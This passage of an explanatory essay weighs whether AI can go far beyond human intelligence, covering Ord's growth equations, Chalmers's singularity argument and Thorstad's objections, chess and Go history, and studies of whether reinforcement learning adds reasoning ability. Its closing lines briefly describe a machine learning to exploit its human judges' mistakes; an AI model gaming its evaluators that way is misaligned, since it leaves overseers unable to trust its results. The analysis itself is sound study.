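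Rapid progress does not show that the limit is far away. Ord describes growth towards a ceiling with the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, where *A* is the system's ability, *K* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate when the ceiling is still distant. The proportional growth rate is therefore *k*(1 − *A*/*K*). If *k* is 50 per cent a year, ability grows at 45 per cent a year when it is a tenth of the way to the ceiling, 25 per cent at halfway and 5 per cent at nine-tenths. Someone who saw only the early years could easily mistake this for growth without limit.

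### Small gains and large advantages

A chess program that considers every possible move has about the same difficulty as the removal firm. If each player has 30 moves to choose from, looking two moves further ahead multiplies the possibilities by 900, so a program a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further. This is a small gain in absolute terms, but the faster program may win nearly every game because it can set traps that its opponent detects two moves too late.

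Machines might therefore still beat us thoroughly even if there is a limit on how much they can improve. Hutter similarly says that among machines close to the maximum possible intelligence, a tiny advantage might decide which one survives or holds power. He compares this to races won by a fraction of a second, though he admits that the analogy is weak.

When luck affects the result, repetition makes a small advantage decisive. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each game wins about 84 per cent of matches of 101 games, and 99.9 per cent of matches of 1,001 games.

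But this does not work in every game. A competent opponent can always force a draw in noughts and crosses, and skill makes no difference in roulette. A better player may also start too far behind to win. Even a perfect chess player would probably lose to a good amateur if it started without its queen and both rooks.

A small advantage is often profitable in markets too. If two traders notice an underpriced share, the one whose order arrives a millisecond earlier may get the whole profit. But the advantage lasts only until competitors buy equally good machines, and the size of the pricing error limits how much any trader can earn from it. Buying in large quantities also pushes the price up, which reduces the profit.

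An advantage over other people is less useful to someone who needs a particular result. Suppose one company can forecast the weather 30 days ahead and its competitors only 10. A wheat trader with the longer forecast could make a fortune because other traders don't have it. A farmer who needs to know whether it will rain in 60 days gets no help from either forecast.

Research that depends on slow experiments has a similar limit. Suppose that testing a drug takes one year of planning and analysis and five years of following patients. A machine that did the planning and analysis instantly would cut the total from six years to five. It could save more time by choosing better drugs to test. If one in ten of the drugs people choose works, they need ten trials on average to find one, or 60 years if they run the trials one after another. If one in five of the machine's choices works, it needs five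 trials on average, or 25 years. Even a machine that always chose correctly would need five years, unless it found a way to get the same evidence without following patients for that long.

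## What must be true for machines to go well beyond the human level

Physics and computation allow machines well above the human level, but such a machine can exist only if a person or another machine manages to build it. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence is mostly about this building process.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers argues from three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
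2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI above the human level soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI above the human level, there will be AI far above it soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI far above the human level, unless something prevents it. Such AI would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In this argument, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

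A defeater, such as a war or a ban, keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. A ceiling at the human level is therefore not a defeater, but it would make the second premise false, since no system would have the ability. A peak could act as a defeater, though. If more intelligence harmed its owner, machines might be able to go further but decide not to. Chalmers allows that machines might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was not in their interests.

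He gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely, and a close enough simulation would be as intelligent as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because the evolution of intelligence may have taken extraordinary luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made this point in commenting on Chalmers. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Chalmers thinks the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is evidence against the need for such luck, but he now relies mainly on the argument from simulation. In 2010 he put the chance of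 human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

### Passing the best humans

The no-peak assumption has three versions, each stronger than the one before. Machines can pass us if people can extend the method that produced human-level AI a little further. Machines can go far beyond us only if many more improvements follow and the gains do not shrink to nothing. An intelligence explosion also requires these improvements to come in quick succession.

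Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible because people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more and more faithfully is not extendible either. But programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. If programming or machine learning produced a human-level machine, it would be odd if the same method could not produce a slightly more intelligent one.

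"Slightly" understates the difficulty, because Chalmers starts from the average person and has to get past the most intelligent one. If the average person is at 70 on some scale and the most intelligent is at 100, the method has to gain more than 30 points, and it could stall before then. Still, the requirement is modest. Someone who rejects it has to believe either that intelligence can't exceed the human level or that our ability to build it happens to end there, and Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

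### Steps that do not shrink away

Going far beyond the human level is harder, because a long series of improvements may add up to very little. McDermott (2012) objected in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* that the series reaches a limit if each increase is exponentially smaller than the one before.

Suppose the best human has an intelligence level of 100 and the first machine to pass us is at 110. That machine designs another, which designs another, and so on. The table shows the level after each round for four patterns of improvement.

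| Round | Each gain half the last | Each gain 90 per cent of the last | Every gain 10 points | Every gain 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 119 | 120 | 121 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 165 | 200 | 259 |
| 50 | just under 120 | 199.5 | 600 | 11,739 |
| Limit | 120 | 200 | none | none |

With gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, machines improve forever but never pass 120. The limit depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain is 90 per cent of the last, the limit is 200, and if each is 99 per cent, it is 1,100. McDermott is right that endless improvement need not get far, but his point alone gives no reason to expect a limit close to the human level.

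Chalmers replies that McDermott overlooked a definition. Chalmers had defined the series so that each machine exceeds its designer by at least some fixed amount, which rules out gains of 10, 5 and 2.5. This defends the logic of his argument, but someone still has to show that each machine could design one that is better by that amount.

The proportionality thesis is meant to show this. According to the thesis, when designers become more intelligent, the machines they can design become more intelligent by the same amount. If people at 100 can design a machine at 110, that machine is 10 points above them, so it can design a machine at 120, 10 points above the one they designed. Chalmers admits that the issues are difficult and that he has no "knockdown argument" that AI far above us is possible. He thinks his whole argument may depend largely on this thesis.

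The thesis has to hold only until machines are far above the human level. If "far above" means a hundred times the human level, a machine that starts at the human level and improves by 10 per cent each round gets there in 49 rounds, and returns could diminish after that without affecting the conclusion. If each round instead added a fixed 10 per cent of the human level, it would take 990 rounds.

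Chalmers offers some support for it. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. He also expects designers to escape the local optima that trap evolution, because a designer who notices a promising design far from the current one can go straight to it.

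The Turing example is weak. It comes from the beginning of a field, when no one had yet made the easiest discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence may not bring greater design ability. And the early computers could not design anything, so they hardly illustrate a designer producing a better designer.

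A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a good test of the reasoning. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, partly because there is a limit to how much the pupils' brains can take in.

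The parody shows that an activity does not lead to an explosion just because it produces more of those who perform it. But AI design would not necessarily stall as teaching does, because a teacher has to work with the pupil's brain as it is, while an AI designer can change the hardware, the learning algorithm and the amount of training.

### Reasons to expect the gains to shrink

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad collects reasons to think that gains will shrink. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that there is good reason to expect a long period of accelerating growth to make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than us.

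Even exponential growth can be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Princeton CITP gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but slowly. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, by contrast, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

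Rapid growth also often stops. A 1960 model fitted the growth of world population up to then and implied that the population would be infinite by 2026. In the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, the population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

#### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries' spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, so companies had to spend far more labour and money to keep pace.

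This problem lies in the supply of ideas, so machines would face it even if they were better researchers. But the figures for chips are less discouraging than they sound. Capacity that doubles every two years for 43 years doubles about 21 times, which multiplies it more than two million times. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over the same period, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If every doubling in the power of chips also doubled the number of AI researchers who could work on the next one, the number of researchers would grow much faster than the effort required.

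Drug research looks much worse than chip research, and nobody knows which of the two AI research will resemble. The work on chips also included building factories that cost billions of dollars, and extra AI researchers could not replace those factories just by thinking.

#### Bottlenecks

One slow component can limit the speed of a whole system. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times as fast. If the nine-tenths becomes only ten times as fast, the whole job takes 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the original time, so it is about 5.3 times as fast.

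This objection is strong against infinite growth but weaker against rapid growth. A process that became ten times as fast would still do a decade's work in a year. For that reason, Ord thinks a tenfold acceleration of AI research could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve did not change.

#### More computing power, smaller gains

Thorstad's other evidence is that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

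For chess and Go, this depends on the scale. The survey measured both in Elo points, and a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in strength. Thorstad could fairly answer that anyone who prefers strength as the measure has to explain why it matters more, and why proportional gains in it should bring proportional gains in the ability to design AI. The proportionality thesis needs that second link, which nobody has shown.

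Thorstad's argument is therefore a good one against confident predictions of an intelligence explosion, but it does little against the claim that machines will surpass us. He allows that falling research productivity may not much hinder progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Going a hundred times beyond us would take much longer if each step were harder than the last, but it could still happen.

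### How fast improvement feeds on itself

Ord discusses an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the ability of AI systems, d*A*/d*t* is its growth rate, *k* is a constant and *r* shows how strongly ability feeds back into growth. Doubling *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*r*. If *r* is 1, the growth rate doubles too, and ability grows exponentially. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if *r* is above 1, the equation implies that ability becomes infinite within a finite time.

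Suppose that the first doubling of ability takes one year.

| *r* | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 1,023 years |
| ½ | 1.4 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 | 6 months | just under 2 years |

Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand, and small differences in *r* determine whether that happens within a human career or takes longer than most empires have lasted. But ability grows without limit in every row, so even weak feedback would eventually carry machines far beyond us unless something else stopped the growth.

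In one economic model that Ord describes, *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. More efficient AI programs let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find further improvements. *λ* measures how much the extra researchers help, and it is at most 1 because some of them duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.2, and growth is explosive. If *β* is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Thorstad and his opponents in effect disagree about whether *β* is greater than *λ*. But *A* in this model is the efficiency of AI programs, so an explosion would mean a great many AI researchers, not necessarily more intelligent ones.

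#### The time each round takes

The equation models improvement as continuous, but machines improve in rounds. Ord calls the time between rounds the generation time, and he thinks most discussions have neglected it.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of speeding them up. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which point computers would have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

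Ord proves that when improvement comes in separate rounds, ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and their finite gains can't add up to infinity. The gains don't have to grow. In Solomonoff's example, ability would also become infinite after four years if every round added the same 10 points.

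A minimum time for each round of improvement seems almost certain. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's chips might take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. A program can revise the instructions it runs under in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes it good at AI research and would probably soon stop helping. If a round could never take less than a month, a machine that gained 10 points a round would eventually settle at a gain of 120 points a year, while one that gained 10 per cent a round would roughly triple its level every year.

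Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Ability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. As machines took over and rounds became shorter, growth would be faster than exponential. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, ability would grow exponentially again at the new, higher rate. Finally, it would level off near a ceiling. The last two phases together follow Ord's equation for growth towards a ceiling, whose graph is the logistic curve.

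A few measurements cannot show where the process will end. If ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, the same pattern could continue indefinitely without ability ever reaching infinity, though many people would conclude that it was heading there. Later developments can also make up for weak growth now, or cancel strong growth.

### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

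AI already does some of the work of improving AI. In what Ord calls minor examples, AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

Automating a large share of the work may speed up a project only a little. If writing code takes 30 per cent of a project's time, making that step instantaneous makes the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast.

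The generation time would be more informative than the share of work that machines do, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it. He is warier of the popular METR time horizon, which is based on how long the tasks that an AI system can complete would take a person. It has grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, in recent years. But a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested and might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

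Suppose an index of AI ability rose by 10 points a year before machines did much of the research. A sustained doubling of that pace would mean 20 points a year. If the index kept rising by 10 while machines took over more of the work, there would be no sign of an explosion.

Even if the pace of progress were steady, machines might be keeping it from slowing as ideas get harder to find. The choice of scale could also hide an acceleration. But a claim that an explosion has already begun needs better evidence than the share of code that machines write.

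### The first species to build a civilisation

Chalmers also gives an argument that does not depend on rates of growth. McDermott remarked that it would be surprising if the lowest intelligence that can build a civilisation were also the highest possible. Chalmers adds that it would be just as surprising if the lowest were *close* to the highest.

The argument assumes that humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, and there is good reason to think so. If intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, they would have started building one soon after they became able to. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, or some 400 generations, which has given natural selection little time to make us much more intelligent. We would therefore be near the minimum however high the maximum was.

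But people with brains about as large as ours lived for more than 200,000 years before anyone farmed. They may have been intelligent enough to farm but lacked a suitable climate or enough accumulated knowledge. *New report*, an announcement of Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, raises the related question of how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees exists because individual humans are cleverer, and how much because humans can pass on what they learn. If most of the gap comes from passing on knowledge, civilisation may require language more than a particular level of intelligence, and we could be well above the minimum intelligence for it.

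A nearby maximum would also be more surprising the longer we think the scale is. Suppose we are at 105 and the highest possible level is equally likely to be anywhere from 105 to 1,000. The chance that it lies within 10 points of us is then about 1 per cent. If the range is only 105 to 120, the chance is two-thirds. So the argument needs an independent reason to believe that the scale is long. Chalmers says that the space of possible computations is vast, and that evolution is unlikely to have come close to exhausting it. The physical limits on computation support him to some extent, since they are far above what a 20-watt brain can do.

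With that support, this is a good argument against a ceiling on intelligence at the human level, but not against what Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff. In that case, higher intelligence is possible, but minds like ours cannot work out how to build it.

### Speed and copies

Chalmers argues that even if there is a ceiling just above human intelligence, machines could still outdo us by being faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He would place such a being at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

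A thousand copies of one good researcher, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 years of thinking in a year. No copy would be more intelligent than the original, and Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence. But the group could do far more intellectual work than any human team.

The physicist David Deutsch doubts that AI would break with the past in this way, because "we already have billions of humans". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies, answers that machines would gain enough from speed, copying and shared goals to transform the world. The point about copying seems strongest. Very few of the world's billions of people can do the work of a leading chip designer, and training another takes decades. A company could copy an equally good program in minutes and run as many copies as it had computers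 for.

Running a machine faster and running many copies of it help with different problems. A thousand copies can search a thousand archives at once. They help much less with a long proof in which every step depends on the one before, which a single fast machine would finish sooner.

Neither helps much when the work depends on slow physical processes. The Manhattan Project is a poor example for Chalmers because much of it consisted of building enormous factories to produce uranium and plutonium. A being that did five years of thinking in a second would still have had to wait for the factories after finishing the design. Drug trials cause similar delays.

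AI research has delays of its own, since researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. If each experiment takes a day and depends on the result of the last, even a thousand very fast copies of an AI get only 365 results a year. The copies also run on chips that the experiments could have used. They could make faster progress by choosing better experiments, but if they were all close to the ceiling, they might not choose much better than the best people do.

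So running faster and in many copies would let machines surpass us in mathematics, programming and other work done mostly in thought or on a computer. In work that depends on slow experiments, their lead could be much smaller.

### What could still prevent it

All three of Chalmers's premises contain the words "absent defeaters", so even if they are true, they do not show that machines *must* go beyond us. A catastrophe could destroy the means of building such machines, or people could decide not to build them. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely defeater, but he is not confident that it would last. Cadets and staff he spoke to at West Point, the American military academy, agreed that their government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

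Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also commented on Chalmers's article, suggested building an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat above the human level that would stop anyone from building another until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubts that this would work, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same intelligence. By the time the nanny was ready, somebody would probably have a more intelligent ordinary machine.

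Companies could pause development. The restrictions Ord lists include limits on how much AI may improve each month and compulsory pauses when it reaches particular levels of ability. But if one company paused and later resumed, or if its competitors carried on, the pause would only delay machines that go well beyond the human level. To prevent such machines by choice, everyone able to build them would have to refrain for as long as that ability existed.

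## What happened when machines reached the human level

If the human level were a ceiling, machines would stop improving when they reached it, and if it were a plateau, they would stall there until somebody found a better method. There is good reason to expect a plateau in some cases, because many machines learn by imitating people. Machines have passed the best people at some tasks, and their progress on those tasks is evidence about both possibilities.

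### Learning by imitation

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, including their mistakes. A model that did this perfectly would write exactly as well as people do.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that an ideal imitator cannot outperform the best of the people it imitates. Suppose three chess players find the best move in some position 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. A program that copies all three equally will find it 60 per cent of the time, the average of the three rates.

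The program can do better if it always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Users of a language model can get this effect by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. The result resembles a majority vote among the people in the training data. If five players each find the right move 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them finds it 68 per cent of the time. With 101 such players, the figure rises to 98 per cent.

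But a vote removes only the mistakes that people don't share. If each player has a 60 per cent chance of falling for the same trap, a majority of the 101 will fall for it 98 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trained programs on games from the chess website Lichess. The programs received each game as a line of text, without the rules or a picture of the board. One learned from players rated up to 1000 on a scale much like Elo, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. At a very low sampling temperature, the first two played at about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third did not surpass the players it had learned from.

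Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who often makes mistakes, while a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 who often makes mistakes. The moves in the third program's training data also varied less, so there was less for a vote to correct. Imitation therefore reached a plateau here, far below the best human players, who are rated above 2800.

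Imitation can also combine what different people know. Suppose a chemist and a historian take a quiz with ten options per question, half on chemistry and half on history. Each always knows the answer in their own subject and guesses in the other, so each gets about 55 per cent. On a chemistry question, the right answer accounts for 55 per cent of their answers on average, and each wrong one for 5 per cent. A program that learned from many such answers and always gave the most common one would get every question right.

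This program beats both experts on the whole quiz, but it knows no more chemistry than the chemist. Imitation could therefore produce a machine that knows more than any single person without surpassing the best specialist in any subject. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

### Chess and Go

Chess programs surpassed human players mostly without imitating them. A traditional program looks ahead through the possible moves and scores the positions they lead to, so it can choose a good move that no person has ever played.

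AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human chess ratings between about 800 for a beginner and 2882, the highest on record. Programs took about 49 years to cross this range, gaining about 42 points a year on average. They kept improving for about another 11 years to reach their highest level as of 2020.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the later part of this climb through the yearly lists of a Swedish chess computer association. The leading program of 1984 had a rating of 1631, and by 2005 the leading program had surpassed the best human players. Programs kept getting stronger after that, whereas their ratings would have flattened at about that time if the human level had been a ceiling.

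Go is a better place to look for a plateau, because Go programs did get stuck. Nearly two decades after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the strongest Go programs still played only about as well as a good amateur. Go has many more possible moves than chess, and nobody knew how to write a program that scored Go positions well.

Progress resumed when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, changed how its programs learned. Its first successful program, AlphaGo, learned partly by imitating human games. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

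In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself. At each turn, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses this output to look ahead. Looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion, and training then adjusts the network to suggest the better move straight away next time. This makes the next round of looking ahead more effective, and the cycle repeats. Because the network always learns from a slightly stronger version of itself, human play doesn't limit how good it can become.

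AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. In May of that year, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked human player. By October, according to AI Impacts, a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months.

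A summary by AI Impacts (2020) includes two other tasks, the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test of recognising what photographs show.

| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | 50 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

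The times vary too much to predict how long machines will take to cross the human range at a new task. But in both games where programs passed the best people, the programs kept improving afterwards. The one long stall happened well below the level of the best human players and ended when the method changed.

Fox lists beating a top professional at Go among the things that prominent computer scientists said no machine would ever do. He concludes that such predictions are at best unimaginative. This history is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it is selective, because a prediction that machines will never do something can only be refuted or remain open, and people remember the refuted ones.

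Self-play also needs a task that a computer can simulate. Many practical problems have unclear rules or would take too much computation to simulate, as the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) points out. For example, a program that can play a million games of Go against itself can't run a million hospitals to find out which way of running them is best.

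### Learning from answers that a program can check

Mathematics has no opponent to play against, but a program can often check the final answer, so reinforcement learning can reward the attempts that got it right. Here too, the target is a correct answer, whether or not a person would have found the same solution.

A common version of the method compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a right answer gets 1 mark and a wrong one gets 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each mark and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes answers like the right ones more likely. But if all eight attempts fail, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

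Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model learns least from problems just beyond its ability. Go does not have this difficulty, because every game has a winner even if both players are terrible.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only brings out abilities it already had. If it only brings out existing abilities, the model may not get far beyond what people already know, because it learned those abilities mainly by imitating people.

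#### The case that it adds little

The usual test gives a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and compares the results. Many attempts can reveal abilities that a single attempt would miss. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

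A made-up example shows how training can have both effects. Suppose the original model solves problem A on 20 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. After training, it solves A on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will almost certainly solve only A.

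*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller model and concludes that this training "does not expand" what a model can do. The training raised the score on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those shares match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

Lucky guesses are a more general problem. Every answer in the American mathematics competition AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this standard, trained models did better than base models however many attempts they had.

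Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the solutions. They checked 25 very hard questions from a test of school mathematics that the original model had got right at least once. On 24 of them, it had reasoned correctly at least once. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where guessing is nearly useless because a program has to pass a series of tests. Luck probably explains some of the original models' success, but not all of it.

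In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) looked for other explanations of the gains by comparing 20 trained models with their originals on physics and mathematics problems. He separated three kinds of improvement: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original got wrong in all eight finished attempts.

When the token limit was tight, the trained models improved mostly by finishing in time. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher within 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the original models got 44 per cent of these problems right and the trained models got 68 per cent. With 64,000 tokens, the original models got 80 per cent right. When the original models already had enough tokens to finish, the gain from training came mostly from getting more answers right.

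Solving new problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five of these successes held up when he ran the models again or read the solutions. But his largest model had 32 billion adjustable numbers, and the result may not apply to much larger models or much longer training.

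Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested where within a solution the gain from training arises. They let an original model write solutions to AIME problems but substituted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. The original model alone got 10 per cent of the problems right, the trained one got 19.3 per cent, and the mixture got 18.4 per cent. Merely making the original model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 per cent.

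The original model may still have lacked much of the ability, even though substitutions were made at only 4 per cent of positions. The solutions were long, so this came to about 250 substitutions in each. Knowing what to do at the few points that matter may also be most of the skill. A grandmaster who chose two of a club player's fifty moves might turn a loss into a win, but that would not mean the club player was nearly a grandmaster.

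#### The case that it adds new abilities

Some of the best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where a model acts and sees the results. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The hardest questions needed two searches in order, such as one to identify a film's director and another to find the director's nationality.

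With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 81 and the original 77. A third version, which learned by imitating expert searches on the same training questions, solved 73. The trained model's lead over the original grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

The trained model gained only five questions and lost one, though. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least this favourable would occur about 11 per cent of the time. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search system, which did better with two attempts than its original version did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts may be too few, since the original models in Yue and colleagues' experiments sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

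Cai and colleagues tried to help models learn from the problems they always failed. In each of three rounds, they gave a model worked solutions to ten problems that it could barely solve and ten that it couldn't solve in 256 attempts. They then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. On average, the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points without the worked solutions.

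A little help can evidently move a model past the point where it would otherwise get stuck. But that help came from a teacher, and no teacher can write a worked solution to an unsolved problem. To surpass the best people in this way, machines would have to find the first solutions themselves, perhaps by breaking hard problems into parts they can already manage.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills and combining them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews similar evidence and adds that a model may be able to solve a problem it has never solved, provided it has the skills the solution requires.

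Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time. It will get all 50 right about once in 120 billion attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed about 8 per cent of the time. For any practical purpose, the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before, even though the training could be described as only making it more reliable at things it could already do.

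So part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A more reliable model solves short problems that the original would have solved within a few hundred attempts, but it can also solve long problems that the original would never have solved in practice. This would allow a machine to surpass people by combining steps that people already know, much as a mathematician can prove a new theorem using only familiar rules of logic. Better reliability would not help if the solution needed a step that the model never takes.

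*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes a middle position. It accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but attributes them to the search, interaction or new information that comes with it. AlphaGo Zero fits this description, because its look-ahead search found moves that its network would not have suggested alone. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved".

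### Where nobody can check the answer

If Ord is right that AI may stall where no clear test exists, machines could end up far ahead of us in some subjects and stuck in others. A program can check a chess result or a formal proof, but not whether a novel is moving or a peace treaty will last.

People can judge the work in such cases, and this would not necessarily limit machines to the judges' own level. A diner can tell that one soup is better than another without being able to cook either, so a cook who learned from diners' preferences could become much better than any of them. But the cook could not keep learning from diners who could no longer taste the difference. Machines that improved only by pleasing human judges might plateau at the best work that people can recognise, which could be well above the best that people can produce.

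Judges also make mistakes, and a machine could learn to exploit those mistakes. Similarly, a student whose teacher gives higher marks for longer essays may learn to write longer essays instead of better ones.

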